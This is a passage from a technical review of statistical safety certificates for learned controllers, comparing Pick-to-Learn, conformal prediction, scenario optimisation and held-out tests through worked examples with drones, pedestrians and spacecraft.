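Both probabilities are for N independent trials that each fail with probability ε. Suppose the engineer has 1,000 samples, the rule selects 10, and β is 0.01. At ε = 0.02465, the expected number of failures Nε is 24.65 and the probability of exactly 10 is about 0.000406. Their product is 0.01, and the probability of more than 10 failures is almost one, so the two sides match. The engineer can state with 99 per cent confidence that V is at most 2.5 per cent.

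Other counts out of 1,000 give these bounds:

| Selected samples k | k/N | Bound with β = 0.01 | Bound with β = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 1% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 50 | 5% | 7.8% | 9.8% |
| 100 | 10% | 13.7% | 16.1% |

The bound always lies above k/N, and Garatti and Campi prove that any valid bound of this kind with β below one half must do so. They also show that the necessary margin shrinks as 1/√N, the same rate as for estimating the probability of a fixed event, so learning from the data does not slow the convergence of the risk estimate. But the explicit margin in their proof is 29 percentage points for 1,000 samples and β = 0.01, so the equation remains the better tool at that size.

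Paccagnan and Tirlea prove that no better bound follows from preference alone. They construct a preferent rule for which the probability of a false bound is arbitrarily close to β. A particular controller can still be much safer than its bound.

### Pick-to-Learn

Ordinary neural-network training is not a compression rule, because it usually draws on the whole data set. According to *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025), no compression scheme for deep networks existed until recently. Pick-to-Learn supplied one by wrapping a loop around whatever training algorithm the engineer already uses. Paccagnan and colleagues describe the loop as follows:

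1. Start with an initial controller and an empty training set.
2. Run the current controller on every sample outside the training set.
3. If it passes all of them, stop.
4. Otherwise, move the sample it handles worst into the training set.
5. Retrain the controller on the training set and return to step 2.

For the drone, each sample could be a recorded gust sequence, and the worst could be the one that pushes the drone furthest below its minimum height. If the loop stops after picking 10 of 1,000 sequences, k is 10 and the bound is the 2.5 per cent calculated above. The bound holds even if the final controller fails on some of the ten, because it already counts them all.

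The loop is preferent because each pick is the worst of all the remaining samples. If the engineer deletes some samples that the loop never picked and runs it again, the worst remaining sample at each step is the same as before, so the loop makes the same picks, trains the same controllers and stops at the same point. This argument requires training to give the same result whenever it receives the same samples in the same order, so any random seed must be fixed.

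The guarantee doesn't depend on anything else about the training algorithm. The bound remains valid even if the algorithm stops at a poor local optimum or relies on a false assumption about the wind. Such mistakes tend to increase the number of picks and raise the bound.

The basic loop continues until no unpicked sample fails, which can take a long time. Paccagnan and colleagues also allow the engineer to stop after a chosen number of picks and add the remaining failures to k. With 8 picked samples and 3 failures among the rest, k is 11. An engineer who wants to compare several stopping points and keep the best controller must divide β among them.

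The same extension can certify several levels of performance at once. The engineer trains one controller and counts how many unpicked samples exceed each of, say, ten cost limits. Each count gives a bound, and together the bounds limit the whole distribution of costs. The chance that at least one of the ten bounds is false is at most 10β.

### The case against setting data aside

A held-out test set and a conformal calibration set both take samples away from training. Paccagnan and colleagues argue that Pick-to-Learn avoids this because every sample can influence both the design and the guarantee.

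In the drone example, the controller trains on only 10 of the 1,000 sequences, and the other 990 serve as tests. The advantage is that the loop selects those 10 after checking all 1,000, whereas a random split may leave the gusts most useful for training in the test set.

In practice, Pick-to-Learn often sets some data aside too. Three of the four groups of experiments described below use a few samples to train the initial controller, and the bound excludes those samples. Choosing the training algorithm's settings can require additional samples. Kong, Donovan and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn*, warn that tuning on the certified data invalidates the guarantee unless the engineer corrects β for the number of attempts, and they recommend using a separate batch. The argument about waste is therefore strongest when the engineer already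 has a training method that works.

### Experiments in four control problems

Paccagnan and colleagues tested the method in simulation, where they could draw thousands of new samples to estimate the true violation probability. Three of the problems give figures that are easy to compare:

| Problem | Samples | Method | Certified bound on V | True V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 2,000 | Pick-to-Learn | 3.4% | 0.7% |
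| | | Conformal prediction | about 3.4% | 2.3% |
| | | Held-out test | at most 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Optimal control | 128 | Pick-to-Learn | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| | | PAC-Bayes | 35.3% | 17.9% |
| Safe synthesis | 50 | Pick-to-Learn | below 36% | shown only in a graph |
| | | Abstraction | 62% | shown only in a graph |

**Reachability.** The task was to find a region that contains the final state of a Duffing oscillator, a standard non-linear system, when its starting state is uncertain. A smaller region is more useful, provided it still contains almost all final states. All three methods fitted the region with the same type of polynomial. Pick-to-Learn used 200 of the 2,000 samples to initialise the fit, and its average bound of 3.4 per cent corresponds to about 36 picks from the other 1,800.

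Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn with conformal prediction and a held-out test. They set the two competing methods to give about the same certificate as Pick-to-Learn or a stronger one, and used the best of nine data splits for each. They report an average area of 0.362 for the Pick-to-Learn region, 0.410 for conformal prediction and 0.405 for the held-out test. The Pick-to-Learn region was therefore more than 10 per cent smaller than the other two, and it also missed fewer new states.

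They attribute this to better use of the data. However, Pick-to-Learn also fits its region to unusually hard samples, and the experiment does not separate the benefit of choosing those samples from the benefit of having more data. Its certificate was also the least accurate of the three, with a bound almost five times the true violation probability, compared with about one and a half times for conformal prediction.

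The main optimal control test used a linear system with one state and a controller with two parameters. A run failed if its cost over nine steps exceeded a fixed limit. The test compared Pick-to-Learn with PAC-Bayes, in which the engineer chooses a distribution over controllers before seeing the data. PAC-Bayes then uses the data to find a better distribution, and its bound includes a penalty that grows with the difference between the two. Pick-to-Learn gave a smaller upper bound on the failure rate and a slightly better controller, but its bound of 29.4 per cent is far too high for a safety guarantee.

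The bound is high partly because failures were common. The loop cannot stop until it has picked every sample on which the final controller fails. With a true violation probability of 16.4 per cent, the controller will fail on about 21 of the 127 samples left after initialisation, and 21 picks give a bound of about 30 per cent. More data would bring the bound closer to the true violation probability, but not below it.

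A second test in this group is the paper's only experiment with a neural-network controller. Two robots started from random positions and had to pass through a narrow opening without colliding, with no disturbances. Paccagnan and colleagues computed risk bounds for the network but had no competing bound to compare them with. The PAC-Bayes study that introduced the problem gave none, probably because it required too much computation.

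In a safe synthesis test, a drone with six state variables had to reach a target within 64 time steps while avoiding obstacles in gusty wind. The test compared Pick-to-Learn with an abstraction method, which divides the state space into cells, estimates a range for the probability of moving between each pair of cells, and plans for the worst case within those ranges. With 50 recorded gust sequences, the abstraction method certified an average success probability of 38 per cent, while Pick-to-Learn certified more than 64 per cent.

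Pick-to-Learn used the same abstraction method inside its loop, but with much narrower probability ranges. The competing method needs wide ranges because its guarantee holds only if they contain the true probabilities. Pick-to-Learn needs the abstraction only to produce a good controller, since its guarantee comes from the number of samples it picks.

In the robust control problem, the system's coefficients were uncertain. The researchers drew 10,000 versions of each of two benchmark systems, one of them a model of a helicopter's longitudinal motion. For each system, they looked for a single feedback controller that would keep the effect of random noise on the output small in all 10,000 versions.

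The comparison was with a classical convex scenario program. To keep the problem convex, that program has to prove stability with the same Lyapunov function, a kind of energy measure, for every version. When the researchers widened the range of coefficients far enough, it found no controller. Pick-to-Learn allowed a separate Lyapunov function for each picked version and used a non-convex solver, and its controllers continued to work well. This is good evidence that requiring convexity can rule out designs that work, which is a worse problem than a loose bound.

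Only the reachability experiment included a held-out test or conformal prediction. The other three show that Pick-to-Learn can beat PAC-Bayes, abstraction and a convex reformulation, but not that it beats testing the finished controller on fresh samples.

### Retraining, loose bounds and tuning

Kong and colleagues, a separate group, applied Pick-to-Learn to a simulated spacecraft landing with uncertain gravity. Their design method uses a simplified linear model, so a controller designed for a 5 per cent violation probability failed in 9.6 per cent of 1,000 new simulations. Pick-to-Learn ran the controller in the full simulator, picked the worst failures and tightened the limits in the simplified model. With 600 simulated rollouts and β = 0.001, it certified a violation probability of 4.9 per cent, and the controller failed in 3.1 per cent of the new simulations.

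A bound of 4.9 per cent corresponds to about ten picks, so the final run needed about eleven controller designs and 6,600 simulations. The team had also run the procedure on 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 rollouts before reaching its target at 600. Because it stopped at the first success, a cautious reader would multiply β by the number of stages allowed, which was at least six.

Retraining a large network after every pick would be much slower. Paccagnan and colleagues suggest starting from the previous weights and taking only a few more training steps, or adding several samples at a time. Both are compatible with this type of guarantee. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) and *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) build the compression set during the training of neural networks that represent safety certificates, such as barrier functions.

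Another option is to make only the last step convex. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) first trains a controller and its certificate by any method, then adjusts some of the parameters by solving a linear scenario program. If the first stage uses separate data, the convex bound depends only on the number of variables in the second. The final adjustment is less flexible, but the engineer can calculate the required number of samples in advance.

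In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) set out to correct a learned estimate of the states from which one racing drone could safely overtake another. They placed a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is easy to update, on top of the original network. They updated only the Gaussian process, so the network did not need retraining. Their variant of Pick-to-Learn also chooses which states to simulate, so it needed fewer simulations than most of the alternatives.

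However, their guarantee was weaker, with a bound on the error rate of about 10 per cent when two state variables could vary and 21 per cent with four. The tightest alternative gave bounds of 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, but it used the most samples and covered only unsafe states wrongly marked as safe. In the two-variable case, 8 of the 10 percentage points came from an extra conformal step that estimates errors in states the team had not simulated, rather than from the picks.

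With standard Pick-to-Learn, the engineer also cannot know the bound before training. If the loop picks 100 of 1,000 samples, the bound is 13.7 per cent at β = 0.01. The engineer must then accept it or try again with more data or a better training method, and each new attempt needs its own share of β.

The samples must still be independent draws from the distribution that defines V, because step 2 of the proof relies on this for each new sample, as the convex proof does.

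The loop also has to run each new controller on the same samples as the last, so a team with a real drone has to replay recorded wind through a model. Kong and colleagues' 4.9 per cent bound likewise applies to failures in their simulator, not on a real spacecraft.

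## The case for conformal prediction: calibrate a finished model or controller

Conformal prediction does not change the controller, so the engineer avoids the repeated retraining that Pick-to-Learn requires. Its supporters value it because it needs few assumptions and little computation, mainly sorting a list of scores.

*Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) applies conformal prediction to trajectories under a neural controller and describes it as model-agnostic and computationally efficient. The engineer treats the learned component as a black box, observing its behaviour without analysing its weights. Unlike the convex scenario bound, the method needs no extra samples for a network with thousands of weights and does not require convexity.

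### The split procedure

Control engineers mostly use split conformal prediction, which keeps training data and calibration data apart. Suppose the drone's landing controller is finished and the nonconformity score is the distance from the centre of the pad at touchdown. The engineer wants a limit that the next landing will respect with 90 per cent probability, so ε is 0.1. The procedure has four steps:

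1. Train the controller on the training data and then stop changing it.
2. Choose the score without looking at the calibration data.
3. Fly n new landings and record their scores.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. This score is the threshold.

With n = 200 and ε = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − ε) is 180.9, so the threshold is the 181st smallest score. If that score is 0.42 metres, the next landing will be within 0.42 metres of the centre with probability at least 90 per cent.

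If n is too small, k is larger than n and there is no finite threshold. Lindemann and colleagues give the minimum as n ≥ (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 landings for ε = 0.1, 19 for ε = 0.05 and 99 for ε = 0.01.

### Why the threshold works

The proof uses only the order of the scores. Suppose that the 201 scores, 200 from calibration and one from the next landing, are all different.

1. The scores are exchangeable, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 201.
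2. If the new score has rank 181 or lower, at most 180 calibration scores are below it. The 181st smallest calibration score is therefore above it, and the new landing stays within the threshold.
3. If the new score has rank 182 or higher, at least 181 calibration scores are below it, and the new landing exceeds the threshold.
4. The new landing therefore stays within the threshold with probability 181/201, or 90.05 per cent.

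In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − ε because of the rounding in step 4 of the procedure. The rounding adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the probability, so the threshold is hardly larger than it needs to be. Ties between scores can only raise the probability.

Step 1 of the proof requires the controller to be finished before calibration. If the engineer adjusts it to improve the 200 calibration landings, their scores will tend to be lower than the score of a new landing, so the new score is more likely to rank high. The calibration landings must also take place in the conditions in which the controller will be used, although weighted and adaptive variants of the method try to correct for differences.

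The result is marginal coverage, meaning that the coverage probability is averaged over calibration sets as well as new landings. Lindemann and colleagues checked it in a simulated task where a robot had to visit two places it could locate only with noisy sensors. The score was the larger of the two sensor errors, and the target coverage was 95 per cent. They ran 500 trials, each with a new calibration set and one new test case. The test score stayed within the threshold in 96.3 per cent of trials with 100 calibration samples, 94.7 per cent with 500 and 95.7 per cent with 1,000.

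### Choosing the score

The proof works for any score, but a poorly chosen score produces a threshold of little use. For example, the drone's learned model is less accurate near the ground, so a single limit on its error would be too wide at altitude and often too narrow just above the pad.

The engineer can instead divide each error by an estimate, fitted on the training data, of how large errors usually are at that height. A threshold of 1.5 then allows errors up to 1.5 times the usual size at the drone's current height. Lindemann and colleagues describe a similar method called conformalised quantile regression, which begins with a model that predicts a range instead of a single value. These methods adapt the limit to the conditions, but the guaranteed probability is still an average over all conditions.

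### Coverage for one calibration set

In practice, an engineer computes the threshold from one calibration set and uses it for every later landing. If the 200 calibration landings happened to be unusually good, the threshold will be too low for all the later ones.

If the scores are independent and continuous, we can calculate how much the coverage varies. If we replace each score with the fraction of all possible landings that would score lower, these fractions are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true coverage of the threshold is the 181st smallest of the 200 fractions. The kth smallest of n such fractions follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, so the coverage follows Beta(181, 20), which has a mean of about 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.02.

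About 95 per cent of calibration sets therefore give a coverage between 86 and 94 per cent, and 47 per cent give less than 90 per cent. With 2,000 landings, the standard deviation of the coverage falls to about 0.007. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, the Beta distribution is a lower bound on the coverage if ties are possible.

For more certainty, an engineer can ask for calibration-conditional coverage, which holds with confidence 1 − β for the calibration set actually drawn. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that split conformal prediction already provides such a guarantee. The engineer only needs to take the threshold from a higher position in the sorted list of calibration scores.

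The calculation is binomial. Call a landing bad if its score is among the worst 10 per cent of all possible landings. The threshold in position k covers less than 90 per cent only if at most 200 − k of the calibration landings are bad. Each landing is bad with probability 0.1, which gives these figures for 200 landings:

| Guarantee of 90 per cent coverage | Position of the threshold | Chance that the coverage is below 90 per cent |
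|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 181st | 47% |
| β = 0.05 | 188th | 3.2% |
| β = 0.01 | 190th | 0.8% |
| β = 10^-6 | 198th | 0.00002% |

Setting the threshold at the 190th smallest score instead of the 181st reduces the chance of insufficient coverage from almost one half to less than 1 per cent. It also raises the threshold, by an amount that depends on how widely the worst scores are spread.

Vovk also gives a formula that avoids the binomial sum. It adds √(ln(1/β)/(2n)) to the failure rate, so the engineer must aim for a rate that much lower than ε. For 200 landings and β = 0.01, the correction is 0.107. This exceeds the ε of 0.1, so the formula gives no usable threshold, while the exact calculation allows the 190th score.

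The simple formula is especially conservative for rare failures because its correction does not shrink with ε. Duchi's *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a short proof of Vovk's result and a correction roughly proportional to √(ε(1 − ε)/n). With 10,000 samples and ε = β = 0.01, Vovk's simple formula adds 1.5 percentage points to the failure rate, while Duchi's adds 0.37. A second formula in Vovk's paper adds 0.40, so most of the improvement was already available in 2012. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes calibration-conditional coverage as an increasingly popular line of work.

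### One score for a whole rollout

A controller that plans ahead needs a limit on the model's error at every step, not only at touchdown. The steps of one flight depend on each other, so the usual solution is to treat each rollout as one sample.

Suppose the learned model predicts the drone's position for the next 50 steps, and the engineer wants all 50 errors to stay within their limits with 95 per cent probability. One option is to calibrate a separate threshold for each step and combine them with a union bound, since the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances. Each step may then fail with probability 0.05/50 = 0.001. By the minimum-sample rule, this requires at least 999 calibration rollouts. With exactly 999, the threshold for each step is the largest error seen at that step.

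The alternative is to score each rollout by its largest scaled error over the horizon. If this score is within its threshold, all 50 errors are within their limits, so 19 rollouts are enough without a union bound.

The scaling matters because prediction errors usually grow with time. Suppose the typical error is 2 centimetres at the first step and 50 at the last. Without scaling, the last few steps would determine the score, and the limit for the first step would be far too wide. If the engineer divides each error by its typical size and finds a threshold of 1.5, the limits are 3 centimetres at the first step and 75 at the last.

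Nineteen rollouts are a bare minimum. The threshold is then the largest of the 19 scores, and its coverage has a 13.5 per cent chance (0.9^19) of being below 90 per cent. To guarantee 95 per cent coverage with β = 10^-6, the engineer needs 270 rollouts, as in the zero-failure test.

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, compared the two approaches with a target of 95 per cent. In one test, a recurrent neural network predicted the paths of simulated pedestrians over 20 steps. In the other, a similar network predicted the altitude of a simulated F16 fighter jet over 25 steps while the jet manoeuvred to avoid the ground. They repeated each test 100 times with different random splits of the data:

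| Test | Coverage with a union bound | Coverage with one scaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, 20 steps | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| F16, 25 steps | 99.3% | 95.3% |

The union bound gives more coverage than the engineer requested because it adds up the failure probabilities of the steps as if no two steps ever failed together. In practice, a bad prediction tends to be bad for several steps in a row. The extra coverage is no benefit, because it requires larger regions, and an engineer who wants 99 per cent coverage can request it directly with the single score.

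The single score gave a larger improvement for the pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this to occasional very large errors in the pedestrian predictions. With 20 steps, the union bound uses the 99.75th percentile of the error at each step, and these errors can make that percentile very large.

The disadvantage of the single score is that someone has to choose the scales. Cleaveland and colleagues find the scales that minimise the threshold on a first set of rollouts, then calibrate on a second set. The sets must be separate because the scales are fitted to the first set, so its rollouts would have lower scores than new ones.

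For the pedestrians, 50 of the 646 rollouts were enough to choose the scales. For the F16, choosing the scales with 400 of the 1,000 rollouts instead of 100 made the regions slightly smaller. But it left fewer rollouts for calibration, so the standard deviation of the coverage rose from about 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points.

### Planning around people and model error

Conformal regions became a planning tool in Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*. They considered a robot or self-driving car that moves among pedestrians. A neural network predicts where the pedestrians will go but does not indicate how far to trust its predictions. Their method adds this information in three stages:

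1. Run the network on recorded pedestrian paths that were not part of its training data, and measure its error at each future step.
2. Calibrate a threshold C for each step, using a union bound over the steps.
3. Plan with model predictive control, keeping an extra distance C from each predicted position.

If the car must stay at least 0.5 metres from every pedestrian and C is 0.8 metres, the planner keeps the car at least 1.3 metres from each pedestrian's predicted position. If the prediction error is at most 0.8 metres, the real distance is at least 0.5 metres.

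The regions grow with the length of the prediction. A complete plan made at the start may therefore be very cautious, and sometimes no plan satisfies all the enlarged distances. The team solves this by replanning at each step with new predictions, and proves a separate bound that covers all the one-step predictions together.

Their guarantee assumes that the car's actions do not change how the pedestrians move. They argue that this is approximately true if the car drives conservatively. The assumption is less plausible at a crowded crossing, where people stop or step back when a car approaches. The recorded paths may not reflect those reactions.

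*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) applies the same idea to errors in the model of the robot itself. Each sample is a complete planning problem, with its own obstacles, starting state, goal and time limit. For each sample, the method plans with an approximate model, executes the plan on the true system and records the largest distance between the planned and actual states. It then uses the conformal threshold of these distances to set how much to enlarge the obstacles and shrink the goal. The method works with any planner that can handle the modified problem, a practical advantage over methods that depend on one type of controller.

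In their tests, this procedure completed substantially more tasks than planning with the approximate model alone. The guarantee applies to a new problem drawn from the same distribution and is marginal, so a difficult layout can have a much higher failure rate than average. It also bounds failures as a share of all problems, including those for which the planner finds no solution after the obstacles are enlarged. If the planner solves only half of the modified problems and ε is 0.1, up to 20 per cent of the plans it executes could fail.

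The experiments also don't fully match the proof. In the proof, the score is the largest deviation over every plan that would work in the approximate model, so that the threshold covers whichever plan the planner eventually picks. Nobody can run all of them on a real robot, so Natraj and colleagues run a finite selection. The threshold may be too small if the enlarged obstacles lead the planner to a kind of plan they did not run.

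### Learned reachable sets

Conformal prediction can also correct a reachable set computed from a learned model. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2023) start from recorded or simulated trajectories of a system with unknown equations. They train a neural network to predict a whole trajectory from its starting state and use verification software to find a set that contains every trajectory the network can predict. Because the network is only approximate, they measure its errors on separate trajectories and enlarge the set by the resulting conformal thresholds.

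The verification step gives a worst-case result for the network, and the conformal step gives a probabilistic result for the system that generated the data. If the enlarged set contains no unsafe state, a new trajectory is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The starting state must come from the same distribution as those in the calibration data, so the result does not hold for every starting state in the permitted region.

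Hashemi and colleagues calibrate each component of the state separately at each step, because position and velocity have different units and a plain sum of their errors would mean little. This requires a union bound over every component at every step. A drone with six state variables and 50 steps has 300 errors to control, so with ε = 0.05 split equally, each can have a failure probability of 1 in 6,000. The minimum is then 5,999 calibration trajectories. A formula in their paper gives 11,999, but the ranking argument does not require that many.

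The scaled score avoids the need for most of these extra trajectories. Dividing each error by its typical size removes the units, so the engineer can take the largest of all 300 scaled errors and again needs only 19 trajectories. The network still has to be accurate enough for the enlarged set to be useful, and training it may take far more data than calibration.

### Learning from flagged failures on a real drone

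Some safety requirements are hard to write as a formula. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) have a person watch a controller and stop each run when it becomes unsafe. They then flag any new state as suspicious if it is close enough to one where the person intervened. Conformal prediction sets the distance that counts as close, so that the warnings miss at most a fraction ε of future unsafe runs.

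Failures are often rare, and setting some aside for calibration would leave even fewer to learn from. The team therefore uses full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, which needs no separate calibration set. It usually requires refitting the model for every possible value of the new sample. But Feldman and colleagues prove that, for the distance to the nearest flagged state, a single threshold calculated in advance gives the same answer. By the ranking argument, a miss rate of 10 per cent requires at least nine flagged failures.

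Saving data this way weakens the guarantee, which holds only on average over different sets of flagged failures. Duchi notes that full conformal methods cannot in general provide a calibration-conditional guarantee. A low miss rate also does not limit false alarms, since a system that always gives a warning never misses a failure.

Feldman and colleagues collected human feedback in a realistic simulator and used it to make a quadcopter's controller more cautious. When the planned path entered the suspicious region, the drone switched to a backup mode that steered it towards states from earlier safe runs. They tested this in 30 real flights over six navigation tasks and report that it improved safety. The flights are evidence that the method works outside simulation, but they are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even 30 successes in a row would show only that V is below 9.5 per cent,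 at 95 per cent confidence. The calibrated miss rate does not bound the modified controller's failure rate either, because it describes warnings about the original controller.

### What calibration after training can and cannot do

Because calibration comes last, the engineer can use almost any design method before it. In *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-free Optimal Control of Linear Stochastic Systems* (2024), Vlahakis, Lindemann and colleagues use this freedom to choose a feedback gain, the number or matrix that determines how strongly the controller reacts to an error. The earlier scenario methods closest to theirs fix the gain in advance to keep the problem convex.

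Vlahakis and colleagues instead divide their recorded disturbances into two sets. They use the first to find a gain that keeps the errors and the control effort small, and the second to calibrate limits for that gain. They then tighten the constraints by these limits and plan the remaining part of the input. They explain that one set cannot serve both purposes, because the scores would depend on a gain that those same scores helped to choose. The calibrated limits remain valid even if the search for the gain stops at a poor solution.

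An engineer can also calibrate a network from an outside supplier without knowing how it was trained, provided that the calibration samples were not in the training data. To raise marginal coverage from 90 to 95 per cent, the engineer only has to choose the new level before seeing the scores and take the 191st smallest of the 200 scores instead of the 181st. A conformal error limit can also serve as the margin in a barrier-function controller, although using it changes which states the system visits.

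Calibration cannot improve the model. Suppose the drone has to fly through a gap with half a metre to spare on each side. One learned model has a conformal error limit of 0.2 metres and another has a limit of 0.7 metres. Both limits are valid at 90 per cent, but only the first leaves room for a path through the gap. More calibration data would make the second limit more precise without making it much smaller. When a robot plans a path among pedestrians, large prediction regions can cause the freezing robot problem, in which the robot stops because it finds no path that is safe enough.

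Calibration also leaves a finished controller unchanged. If the pad has a radius of 1 metre and the conformal threshold for the touchdown distance from its centre is 1.4 metres, the engineer learns that the controller is not accurate enough, but the drone will land no closer to the centre than before. To reduce the distance, the engineer must improve the controller and calibrate it again on new flights.

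## Do the two methods give different guarantees, and is a plain held-out test better?

Scenario optimisation produces a design, while conformal prediction produces a threshold for a design that already exists. But when the engineer has only one number to choose, both methods give the same number with the same guarantee. In the landing example, the engineer sorted the touchdown distances of 200 landings and took the 181st smallest as the threshold. That threshold also solves a scenario program with one design variable.

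### A conformal threshold as a scenario program

Let R₁, …, R_m be the calibration scores. The engineer discards the r largest and solves:

minimise q, subject to Rᵢ ≤ q for every remaining score.

The solution is the largest score that remains. With m = 200 and r = 19, it is the 181st smallest.

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) showed that any split conformal threshold solves a program of this kind. O'Sullivan and colleagues then proved a connection in both directions. The program always has exactly one support constraint, the largest remaining score, so it is fully supported. Repeatedly removing the largest score is the cascade of Romao and colleagues with batches of one, and every discarded score lies above the final threshold. The scenario bounds are then exact, provided the scores are independent and ties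 have probability zero.

With d = 1, the limit on the mean violation probability, (r + d)/(m + 1), becomes (r + 1)/(m + 1). For the 181st score this is 20/201, or 9.95 per cent, which agrees with the coverage of 181/201 from the ranking argument. Keeping the limit at or below ε requires m ≥ (r + 1)/ε − 1. If the engineer discards nothing, r = 0 and this becomes the minimum-sample rule, m ≥ 1/ε − 1.

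The guarantee with a confidence parameter carries over as well:

P(V > ε) = Σ C(m, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(m−i), with the sum running from i = 0 to r.

With one variable, the extra factor in Campi and Garatti's discarding bound is C(r, r) = 1, so choosing which scenarios to drop does not loosen the bound. For 200 landings with r = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.8 per cent, the same as Vovk's calculation gives for the 190th score. Marginal and calibration-conditional coverage therefore describe the same kind of threshold, and either method can provide both.

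### From a conformal score to the scenario bound

The reverse direction starts from a scenario program, such as the ten-thrust plan with its 643 gust sequences. O'Sullivan and colleagues score each sequence by how far the drone drops below its minimum height, so a negative score means that it stays above. They compute the scores for a plan that takes all the sequences into account, including a new one. The argument then has three steps:

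1. Suppose the old plan passes the new sequence. Adding the sequence leaves the plan unchanged, and its ten support constraints keep a score of zero. The new sequence scores below zero, so at least ten others rank above it.
2. Suppose the old plan fails on the new sequence. The new sequence is then a support constraint of the recomputed plan and scores zero. At most nine of the old sequences also score zero, so the new one is among the ten highest.
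3. The new sequence is no more likely than any other to be among the ten highest of 644. The old plan therefore fails on it with probability at most 10/644.

Calafiore and Campi obtained the same bound by counting support constraints. The derivation here uses full conformal prediction, because the plan used to compute the scores depends on the new sample. Split conformal prediction would keep the plan fixed.

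O'Sullivan and colleagues prove this direction only for fully supported programs without discarding. Calafiore's extension to discarded scenarios requires neither full support nor convexity, but it does not cover every method of discarding. Calafiore describes the result's value as mainly interpretive, since scenario theory already contained the mean bound for convex programs. Neither derivation gives a confidence parameter in this direction.

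### What changes with several design variables

In the one-variable program, the controller and the score are already chosen, and the samples only set the threshold. A scenario program can choose all ten thrusts together, but it needs 643 scenarios instead of 270. Split conformal prediction has no step for choosing the thrusts, and the full conformal derivation takes the plan from the scenario program and only bounds the plan's mean risk.

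An example from Calafiore falls between these two cases. A linear model predicts the output of a noisy non-linear system four steps ahead, and 120 calibration runs are used to set a separate error limit for each step. The engineer allows risks of 4, 5, 6 and 7 per cent at the four steps and adds them with a union bound. With 92.6 per cent confidence, the probability of exceeding at least one limit is then at most 22 per cent. In simulations, the true probability averaged about 6 per cent.

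The four limits also form a scenario program with four variables, with six samples discarded in total. For the same limits and confidence, Campi and Garatti's discarding bound is about 18 per cent. It is lower than the union bound because the six discarded samples count as exceptions to one joint requirement, whereas the union bound comes from analysing each step separately. Both figures are still far above 6 per cent.

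Another option is to calibrate the largest error over the four steps as a single score. Calafiore found that this gave slightly tighter limits overall, but the limits were the same at every step. Separate limits let the engineer decide where to be cautious. With the total risk held at 22 per cent, moving the caution from the early steps to the later ones reduced the largest input a simple planner could apply from an average of 0.35 to 0.24, and the probability of exceeding the real output limit from 1.7 to 0.25 per cent.

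Work on conformal prediction has begun to close this gap. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) cites a new method that optimises conformal prediction sets with several calibration variables.

### A held-out test with failures

The zero-failure bound covers only a perfect test record. If a finished controller fails k of N independent tests, the bound on V is the value of ε that solves

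Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) = β, with the sum running from i = 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of k or fewer failures when the failure rate is ε. Control engineers call the calculation binomial tail inversion, and statisticians call the result the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. If the drone fails 3 of 1,000 landings (an observed failure rate of 0.3 per cent) and β is 0.001, V is at most 1.30 per cent.

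The bound depends on a count that the engineer sees only after the test, but it is still valid:

1. More failures always give a higher bound. Let k* be the largest count whose bound lies below the true V.
2. The bound is false only if the test produces k* failures or fewer.
3. If the failure rate were equal to the bound for k*, this would happen with probability β. The true rate V is higher, which makes so few failures less likely still.

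The chance of a false bound is therefore at most β. The engineer does not have to decide in advance how many failures to accept, as long as the controller and the number of tests are fixed.

This is the sum from the convex scenario bound, with k + 1 in place of d. A finished controller that fails 9 of 643 tests therefore receives the same certificate as a ten-thrust plan designed on 643 scenarios, a V of at most 5 per cent with β = 10^-6. The same sum applies to a conformal threshold with k discarded scores. The order of decisions differs, because in a held-out test the engineer fixes the region or controller and then learns its risk, while in calibration the engineer fixes the risk and then learns how large the region must be.

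Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* that the plain test is often the better choice. In one of their examples, 138 of 1,500 simulated trajectories left the predicted region at some point, a rate of 9.2 per cent. The upper bound on the true rate, with β = 10^-9, is 14.4 per cent. With no failures, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N. When the observed rate is above zero, the gap between the bound and that rate shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N.

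They also compared the test with the wait-and-judge method, which counts support constraints after the design is finished. Each method had 3,000 samples with which to fit a region around the final states of a system and bound its risk. One system was the Duffing oscillator, and the other was a quadrotor model with six state variables. The held-out test divided the samples between fitting and testing, while wait-and-judge used all of them for both:

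| Method | Samples for fitting | Samples for testing | Bound for the oscillator | Bound for the quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | 100 | 2,900 | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
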